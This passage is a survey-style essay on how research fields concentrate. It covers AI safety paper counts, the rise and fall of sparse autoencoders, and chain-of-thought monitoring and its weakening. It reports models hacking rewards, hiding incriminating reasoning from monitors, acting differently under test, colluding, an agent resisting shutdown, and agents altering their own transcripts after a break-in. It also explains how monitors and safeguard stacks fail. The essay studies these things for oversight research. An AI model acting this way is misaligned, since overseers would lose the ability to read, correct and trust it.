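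Switching costs can lead people to neglect a promising alternative even when they are free to try it. Fishman and Hancox-Li give the example of spiking networks, whose units send a signal only when their input changes, as brain cells do. These networks use much less energy than ordinary ones, and researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but they run poorly on standard chips. Brain cells also transform each input before adding the inputs together. Programmers could often copy this by changing a single line of code, but few have, and high switching costs can't explain why. Most researchers aren't trying to imitate the brain, and perhaps those who tried the change gained nothing from it.

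Unification has also made it easier for researchers to move between subjects, though they now find it harder to leave the shared method. A specialist in vision can now read a paper on language, because both fields use transformers.

### When a community gains by disagreeing for longer

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to study how long a scientific community should keep pursuing competing methods. In his 2007 model, researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each researcher uses the method that currently seems better, shares the results with certain colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Researchers who have given up the new method produce no more evidence about it.

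Suppose the old method works half the time. The new one works 60 percent of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Five researchers start 60 percent confident in the new method, which means odds of 1.5, and each tries it ten times. A researcher who sees only four successes has two more failures than successes, which lowers the odds to 1.5 / 1.5² = 0.67, or 40 percent confidence, and so goes back to the old method.

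| | Results that each researcher sees | Chance that all five give up after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything | 50 | about 6 percent |
| Nobody shares anything | 10 | about 1 in 8,000 |

When researchers share results, each has better evidence, but because they all have the same evidence, one unlucky round can permanently end work on the better method. If they don't share, each has a 17 percent chance of giving up on that method, but others will almost certainly continue. Zollman found that researchers in a sparse network, where each hears from only a few colleagues, took longer to agree than those in a fully connected one but were more often right. Those who continue can later persuade those who gave up to return.

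In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. They returned to it only in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacteria responsible. Zollman also showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because people with strong initial beliefs keep testing a method after a few bad results. A community with both stubborn members and poor communication does badly, because its members may never agree.

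The benefit is limited to hard problems. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that it shrinks or disappears when the community is large, when each round produces plenty of data, or when one method is much better than the other. Under those conditions, full communication is reliable as well as faster.

The contest between neural networks and support vector machines around 2000 fits the conditions for useful disagreement fairly well. The best versions of the two were almost equally accurate on digits, and nobody could yet test either method on millions of photographs. It was useful that Hinton and LeCun stubbornly kept working on neural networks. In 2012, a deep network won the ImageNet contest so clearly that there was little to gain from further disagreement about how to recognise objects.

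### When everyone asks the same AI

AI tools may now make researchers agree sooner. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers from across the sciences, in which Hao and others found that AI tools increased individual researchers' output but narrowed the range of themes they studied collectively.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) uses a simulation to work out when such narrowing does harm. Each of 100 researchers has to make 20 choices, each between two options, such as which data to collect and which program to use. The value of each choice depends on several others, so a researcher can get stuck where no single change helps, even though a quite different combination would be much better. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful colleague, tries changing one choice, or asks an AI system, which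 can advise on ten of the 20 choices. The simplest AI system advises everyone to make those ten choices the way the most successful researcher currently makes them.

This advice reduced the diversity of approaches by 25 percent on average. All the simulated communities eventually agreed on one approach, with or without AI, so the advice reduced diversity by making them agree sooner. When the ten choices the AI advised on were largely independent of the other ten and people asked it only some of the time, the community ended up with better solutions than it would have found without AI. When the two halves depended on each other, the advice often didn't suit a researcher's other choices, and heavy use left the community worse off.

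AI advice was more likely to harm communities with more expertise. If each researcher could explore only five of the 20 choices unaided, the advice brought a small lasting gain. If each could explore 15, it still helped in the early rounds, but the community frequently settled on a worse solution than it would have reached without the advice.

Picking at random among the advice of the top tenth of researchers helped only when the two halves were nearly independent. Advice fitted to each researcher's situation worked much better and, with light use, preserved or slightly increased diversity. However, this second system is highly idealised, because it always identifies the single change that would help a given researcher most. The simple system is unrealistically limited, because it can only pass on what some researcher is already doing. Even the idealised system worked better when researchers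 spent their own time exploring the ten choices it could not advise on.

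## Where AI safety research is concentrated

Technical AI safety research changes, tests or studies AI systems to prevent them from causing serious unintended harm. In the 2010s the best-known research agendas developed mathematical theories of how an intelligent agent would behave. Most safety researchers now run experiments on language models, and three topics account for 72 percent of their papers at the main conferences.

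### From agent theory to language models

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI much more intelligent than people could wipe them out. No such system existed, so early researchers studied idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score. If somebody is about to switch off such an agent, and it expects to score 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't, it will disable the switch even if doing so lowers its score by 1, because 9 is more than 0. In 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, looked for a scoring rule that would remove this incentive without creating a new problem, but found none that fully worked.

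In 2016 Dario Amodei and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. When chatbots came into wide use a few years later, safety researchers could experiment on general-purpose systems that sometimes misbehaved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

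### What the conference papers are about

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, counted safety papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. A language model went through the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and picked out 3,172 that might be about safety. A second, more detailed pass kept the 2,182 for which safety was a main goal:

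| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how a model works inside | 761 | 34.9 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 422 | 19.3 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work they cannot check unaided | 113 | 5.2 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of agents | 37 | 1.7 |
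| Scheming and deception | Test whether models secretly pursue other goals | 14 | 0.6 |
| Control | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do | 2 | 0.1 |
| Twelve other topics | | 435 | 19.9 |

Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6 percent in 2025 (8 of 1,282). Like the rivals of deep learning after 2012, it stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

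The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva used a narrow definition, centred on misaligned or dangerous behaviour by highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller also included work on making any model robust or reliable. Of the papers in both collections that they classed as safety, Silva classed only 27 percent the same way. The language model's labels are a smaller worry. A second model's labels matched for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them in the first pass, but matched less often on whether safety was a main goal.

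The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on control and scheming appears. Silva found two papers on control in six years, whereas the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual list of research, includes 22 publications on control from a single year. The conference figures therefore don't show that almost nobody works on these dangers.

Silva is concerned with harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 abstracts mentions. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. However, only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Safety and ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own field, which accounted for 83 percent of collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's network of people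 who had written at least two papers.

### How many people work on it

The Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 full-time workers adjust models after pretraining to make them behave better. A separate count from September 2025 gave a total of about 620 technical safety researchers. The two counts cover largely different people, so the ratio between them, about four-fifths, is not a reliable estimate of the share of the field doing this kind of work.

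The 500 work on teams at AI companies that turn a pretrained model into a product, and much of their work is also ordinary product development. The 620 are staff at 68 organisations or teams that the compiler identified as working on safety. Only 90 people on that list are at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so few of the 500 can be among the 620. About 120 people on the list are at organisations that work mainly on interpretability, and eight are at organisations that work mainly on agent foundations. One group, Apart Research, is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and a reader pointed out that the list omits academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

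The Shallow Review describes many of its own limits on its *Methodology* page. Its compilers used only public information and mostly found "legible" work, meaning work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. A language model filtered the links first and systematically missed some, so the compilers went through the rest by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company in the list, reported that the titles of its three entries matched no real papers, although the links were correct. A critique listed beside them didn't exist, and its web address was a placeholder of the kind that language models produce.

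### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count, and for about two years much of that work centred on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can learn little by examining them one at a time. Units probably respond this way because the model represents each idea as a direction, a pattern across many units, which lets it store more ideas than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find these directions.

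It takes the list of numbers h that a layer of the model produces and turns it into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry in z is the strength of one "feature". It then tries to rebuild h as b + Dz, where the columns of the table D are the features' directions and b is a constant. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the general form of what training minimises. In the simplest version it is the average of

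‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and the second charges a price λ for using features.

Suppose a layer has two units with outputs (3, 4), b is zero, and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the outputs exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Training also favours understating that feature's strength, because reducing it to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. Some later versions avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

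After training, researchers collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly and try to name what those passages have in common, without having to decide in advance what to look for.

### Why it became popular

In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable features in small language models. The next year Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. People hoped that the same method would reveal features for deception or hidden goals.

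Sparse autoencoders also became easy to use. Google DeepMind released a large set of them, already trained, for its open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone look through their features. These were increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. Newcomers could also easily measure whether a new design was an improvement, by checking if it reconstructed the model's activations more accurately with the same number of features. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were making sparse autoencoders work on larger models and studying them further.

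Nobody had a list of a model's true features, so researchers could not check whether an autoencoder had found them. A better score showed only that the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations more accurately.

### The results of 2025

In March 2025 the same team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published a test of whether the method helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that included new jailbreaks.

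The rival method was a linear probe, in effect a single perceptron unit that reads the numbers from a layer. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's numbers, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

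The autoencoders did help the team find irrelevant differences between the harmless and harmful examples, such as whether they ended in a bracket, which the team removed before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. Smith and colleagues did not think the comparison's result alone justified changing direction, but other groups had reported similar failures when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them.

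In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), one of those other groups, looked for conditions in which sparse autoencoders should have an advantage, and found that simple alternatives did as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the alternatives. Early results often looked promising, but the improvement kept disappearing once they had worked hard enough on the alternatives.

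This comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis would call a mistake if the goal is to detect a known danger, because linear probes were well known, needed little compute and were available throughout. But a linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing to detect, so the same judgement does not apply to finding dangers that nobody has thought of. The excitement of 2023 and 2024 was mostly about finding unknown features, and the tests of 2025 provide much less evidence about that.

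### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team would instead choose a concrete safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had helped found the approach it gave up. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

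Anthropic's team moved the same way during 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed to break models down into parts and explain how the parts interact, but now prefers work that could help safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so developers have more need to monitor what happens inside the model. The team has built other tools, including one trained to translate a model's internal numbers into ordinary text.

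*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the new approach favours methods that beat a simple alternative over methods that produce understanding. It also warns that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words can describe thoughts the model never had. The first objection resembles Bourlard's complaint about speech recognition, but sparse autoencoders had much more opportunity to show an advantage than a single yearly contest.

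Research on sparse autoencoders continues despite the results of March 2025. The Shallow Review lists 44 publications on such methods between December 2024 and November 2025, more than for any other agenda except red-teaming, although some of this work must have been under way before those results. In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and found that the method's value depends on the task and on the strength of the alternative. One comparison tested ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adds the average difference between the model's internal numbers for two sets of texts, scored 84.5, while a version using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions changed different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

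The survey also covers tests on artificial data, where the true features are known. One common design recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. In a real language model, nobody knows the right setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for the features in open-ended exploration, where Smith and colleagues also expected them to remain helpful.

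The lock-in was fairly weak. Two leading laboratories changed course within about three years, and switching took little effort because a linear probe needs no new hardware and very little training. But the correction came largely from people who had promoted the method, and it might have taken longer if fewer of the field's leaders had been willing to test their own work.

### What steers the choice of topic

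Companies influence research topics most directly by employing people. They pay most of the roughly 500 workers who adjust models after pretraining, and their needs change what their researchers study. Lindsey says one reason for his team's new priorities is that the company has to find out what caused recent misbehaviour by Claude.

Companies also control access to the best models. Silva found that 38 percent of safety papers analyse a model's internal workings, which outsiders can do only if the weights are public. The language-steering comparison used a Llama model with eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. Only 0.8 percent of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems.

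Mentoring programmes pass on the interests of established researchers. Kantamneni and Engels note in their post that they did their study under Nanda in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Engels later co-wrote the Google DeepMind team's account of its change of strategy. Both Nanda's enthusiasm and his doubts spread this way. Anthropic runs its own fellowship. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a fellow's project that improved the J-lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate thoughts that Lindsey's team had introduced earlier that year. Starting from a mentor's question is a sensible way to learn, but it means that many careers can change direction when a few mentors change their minds.

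Publication norms favour results that a computer can score. Almost 94 percent of the papers in Silva's count relied on automated metrics, while about 1 percent studied people. Negative results are also less likely to be published. Kantamneni and colleagues noted how few negative results about sparse autoencoders existed, and Smith and colleagues published theirs as an informal post because they didn't think the results suited a paper.

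There is less evidence about funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest in the field and paid for the Shallow Review, which no longer collects funding figures. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leading the funder's work on how much advanced AI might matter, then moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. This shows that the funder and the company draw on the same small group of people, but not that grants pushed researchers towards any particular topic, the way ARPA's money did in the 1960s.

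### The case that the field is broad

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a very different picture in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, added papers cited by or connected to 11 influential ones, and read 383 papers in full. They sorted these by risk into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour such as an agent tampering with its own reward. The methods ranged from new algorithms and simulated agents to philosophy, and about 10 percent of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. One cluster of work concerned support vector machines and random forests.

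Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings differ from Silva's mostly because of definitions and dates. They counted ordinary reliability as safety, while Silva put it in a separate class, and they finished their search in November 2023, just before the number of papers on language models rose sharply. They also left out online forums, where much of the work on agent theory appears. Their review is good evidence that safety research in the broad sense draws on many methods, but it doesn't show whether work on the most capable systems has narrowed since the search ended.

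Concentration may also be reasonable. Language models are the most capable general systems that exist, and an experiment on one can expose a wrong idea within weeks. For example, researchers were able to compare sparse autoencoders with a simpler method on thousands of labelled requests and then change course. A theory about agents that nobody has built can't be tested this way, so a field that rewards measured results will give it little attention whether or not it is right.

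## What today's safety methods assume about the models

Most safety methods depend on facts about today's language models that may not hold for their successors. Four common kinds of method depend on these:

| Method | What it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model does its hard thinking in text that people can understand | Models that reason without text |
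| Interpretability tools | The model stores information where the tools look, in a form they can read | A design that stores or moves information differently |
| Evaluations | The model in use behaves like the model that was tested | Learning after the test, or different behaviour during it |
| Preference training | Judges can recognise a good answer | Work too difficult for the judges to check |

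### Why models reason in text

Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Developers have a second model read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described this as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its 41 co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

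Their argument starts from the design of the transformer, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which it then reads as input. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, must then pass through the text at least nine times. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

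The argument covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, models often write it out anyway, but they may stop. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model might leave the incriminating part out of its written reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Still, the method has worked in practice. Models that exploited faults in their reward have often written phrases such as "Let's hack".

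Korbak and colleagues name several developments that could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers rewards only the result, so with enough of it the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may make the text a less faithful record. New architectures might let models do long calculations without writing anything. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) acknowledges that, for monitoring to work, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" (large language models) whose reasoning people can monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning through their design choices.

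### Signs of change in 2026

In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

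draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the architecture is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With four passes, the 60-layer model could do 240 steps between tokens, so the 600-step calculation would have to pass through the text only twice. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a way to estimate this number of hidden steps. Redwood also wants companies to disclose designs that greatly increase it.

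OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, whatever its architecture. According to the company's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors had asked developers in the 2025 paper to measure and report how easily their models can be monitored.

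Ordinary progress can also make models harder to monitor. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and others, OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but the team concluded that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

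Other groups report the same trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models it tests before release. The institute describes reading a model's reasoning and actions as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm.

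Some evidence suggests that training can reverse the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. Monitoring improved in all three models they tried to repair. But they had chosen models whose reasoning had become less informative through particular kinds of training, so the result doesn't show that the same remedy would work on a model whose architecture lets it do without written reasoning.

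### Monitoring a model that doesn't write

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitoring needs written reasoning. They compared four versions of a small Llama model with one billion weights. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two replaced the written steps with a few lists of numbers that the model fed back into itself. Some questions included a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1,020. A monitor had to work out from the run with the hint whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

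They scored each monitor by how often it would rate a random case in which the hint had changed the answer above a random case in which it had not. Guessing scores 0.5. The most reliable monitor overall was a probe of the model's internal numbers. These are its scores on types of question it had not trained on:

| Version of the model | Mathematics | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 0.90 | 0.88 |
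| Reasoned in text | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Reasoned in numbers, first method | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Reasoned in numbers, second method | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The lack of readable reasoning made little difference on mathematics, but on social questions the probe did hardly better than guessing for one of the models that reasoned in numbers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to a model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in text.

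Written reasoning helped mainly when it failed to support the answer. When the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning failed to support the new one in 79 percent of mathematics cases but only 26 percent of common-sense cases, where a model can more easily write a plausible argument for any answer.

The experiment is encouraging, but it covers one small model that the team had trained to follow hints, and it doesn't include looped transformers. Like other probes, this one needed labelled examples.

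### Interpretability tools on other architectures

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders read the numbers that layers pass to each other. Recurrent and hybrid models also have these numbers, so there is some reason to expect the tools to work on them. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested three methods developed for transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, and found that most of the methods worked. The three methods were steering a model by adding a direction to its internal numbers, reading its developing predictions from the middle layers, and recovering true answers from models trained to give false ones.

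Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau studied how Mamba recalls facts, also in 2024. They found that the important steps happen in similar places in Mamba and in transformers, and they inserted new facts using a method developed for transformers. But they had to adapt a technique that blocks attention between chosen words, since Mamba has no attention. The results suggest that the basic methods transfer, but they are weaker evidence that the methods would catch a dangerous hybrid, because these models were much smaller than the leading hybrids of 2026.

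Models that reason in numbers rather than words are harder to interpret. When Ferreira and colleagues translated the hidden steps into words, the translations for mathematics problems often included numbers from the calculation, but those for common-sense questions were mostly unreadable fragments.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists about ten assumptions behind steering, including that a model learns roughly human concepts. To find a direction for honesty, researchers compare examples of honest and dishonest text. They couldn't prepare such examples for a concept that no person has. *Loss of Oversight*, an AI Security Institute study from May 2026, found that experts disagree about how far models will develop non-human concepts and whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant.

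Investigators still rely heavily on what models write. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the two outside organisations investigating the break-in relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and could not query the main model involved. One of the organisations, METR, judged that agents had made small changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

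### Learning after the test

An evaluation tests a model with one set of weights. Companies usually keep the weights fixed between releases, so the results apply to the model that people use. If a model kept learning from its work, its behaviour could change after it passed the evaluation.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models a little extra training to write insecure computer code, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tests run before the extra training would have given no warning of this. A model that learned continuously might not react the same way, but testers would have to keep checking it. Evaluations also rely on a model behaving the same when nobody is testing it. Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and that this can affect their behaviour.

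Preference training depends on its judges and its reward model, and RLHF can learn to exploit the mistakes of both.

### Why shared assumptions matter

No safety method is reliable enough alone, so developers combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. This strategy is called defence in depth, and it works well only if the methods fail for different reasons.

If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. Now suppose each still fails 10 percent of the time, but a shared cause, such as a model that no longer reasons in text, defeats both in 5 percent of cases. Each must then fail in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.1. If those other failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 percent of all cases.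 A third safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 5 percent, whereas three independent safeguards would all fail in 0.1 percent of cases.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases, but if their failures always coincided, they would all fail in one case out of ten. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques to see which failures they might share. Besides RLHF, AI feedback and debate, they include:

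- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result.

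They ask whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to adopt it, for instance because it makes the AI less capable. Capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Several AIs may collude. Emergent misalignment may occur. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

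| Technique | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
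| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique could fail under that condition. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, could all fail under the same five conditions, so combining them protects much less than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since poor carry-over is the only condition under which both could fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

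Six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 29 research agendas that address a similar problem, more than for any other on its list of 13. It counts none for the problem that a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

Dung and Mai call the judgements in their table exploratory, and some are uncertain by their own account. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to pretence and collusion, and that very high capability could defeat Scientist AI, but their table is more favourable on all three points. They also expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability, which is hard to accept if it depends on models having human concepts. Nor can the table be used to measure how strongly the methods' failures are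 correlated, because nobody knows how likely each condition is.

### Average performance and rare disasters

Safety researchers may also share a weakness in how they test their methods. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research has inherited its standards of evidence from a field with a different aim. A safety claim has to show that a model won't do something, even in rare cases or when somebody is trying to make it fail, whereas a benchmark shows what a model can do and usually rewards its average score.

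Suppose a model answers 99 percent of requests well but does something disastrous once in 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 typical requests would have a 90 percent chance of triggering no disasters. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 a day. Testers would need about 30,000 random requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Random tests are less useful if the failures occur mainly when an attacker looks for them or when the model's input doesn't look like a test.

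Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI researchers can't calculate such a figure because they have no comparable record of accidents and the systems keep changing. Navaie instead takes from aviation the principle that a claim needs stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found no independent check of any paper's central claim. The three papers on red-teaming and the one on robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but the four on RLHF and the two on interpretability did not. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. One person coded this small sample, so the figures are only a first indication, and the argument doesn't depend on them. A larger study is under way.

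### Agendas that rest on other assumptions

Several smaller agendas would be less affected if today's language models gave way to something else.

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of agency, goals and optimisation that would apply to any sufficiently capable agent, whatever it was built from. The field's main weakness is its distance from real systems. A theorem about an agent that always maximises a fixed score is of little use for understanding a language model unless someone can show that the model behaves like that agent.

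Steven Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI systems to learn somewhat as people do. As *New Version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises his view, most of the cortex learns from scratch, while older parts of the brain provide the basic drives that motivate people. A similar AI would have an explicit reward function, so the main safety problem would be to design a good one. The obvious objection is that his work depends on a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist. Part of the case for expecting it is that language models are poor at carrying out long plans on their own, but they have improved quickly. Ward and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task these models can reliably complete doubles every few months.

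Guaranteed-safe AI would let an AI's output take effect only after a proof that the output meets a formal definition of safety, given a mathematical model of the world. For a chemical plant, the definition might be that the pressure never exceeds a certain limit. People would need to check the AI's proofs, but not understand the AI itself. Someone must still define safety and model the relevant part of the world accurately, which is much harder for an assistant that deals with people than for a pressure valve. Dung and Mai point out that a system can satisfy a definition that is too narrow and still cause a disaster.

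Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have one part that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also check the proposed actions of a separate agent. Dung and Mai mainly object that it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little reason to build it. They add that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a system that only answered questions could manipulate people. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2024* quotes the researcher Adam Gleave doubting that the ambitious versions of this theoretical work were tractable. A commenter objected that Gleave gave no reasons.

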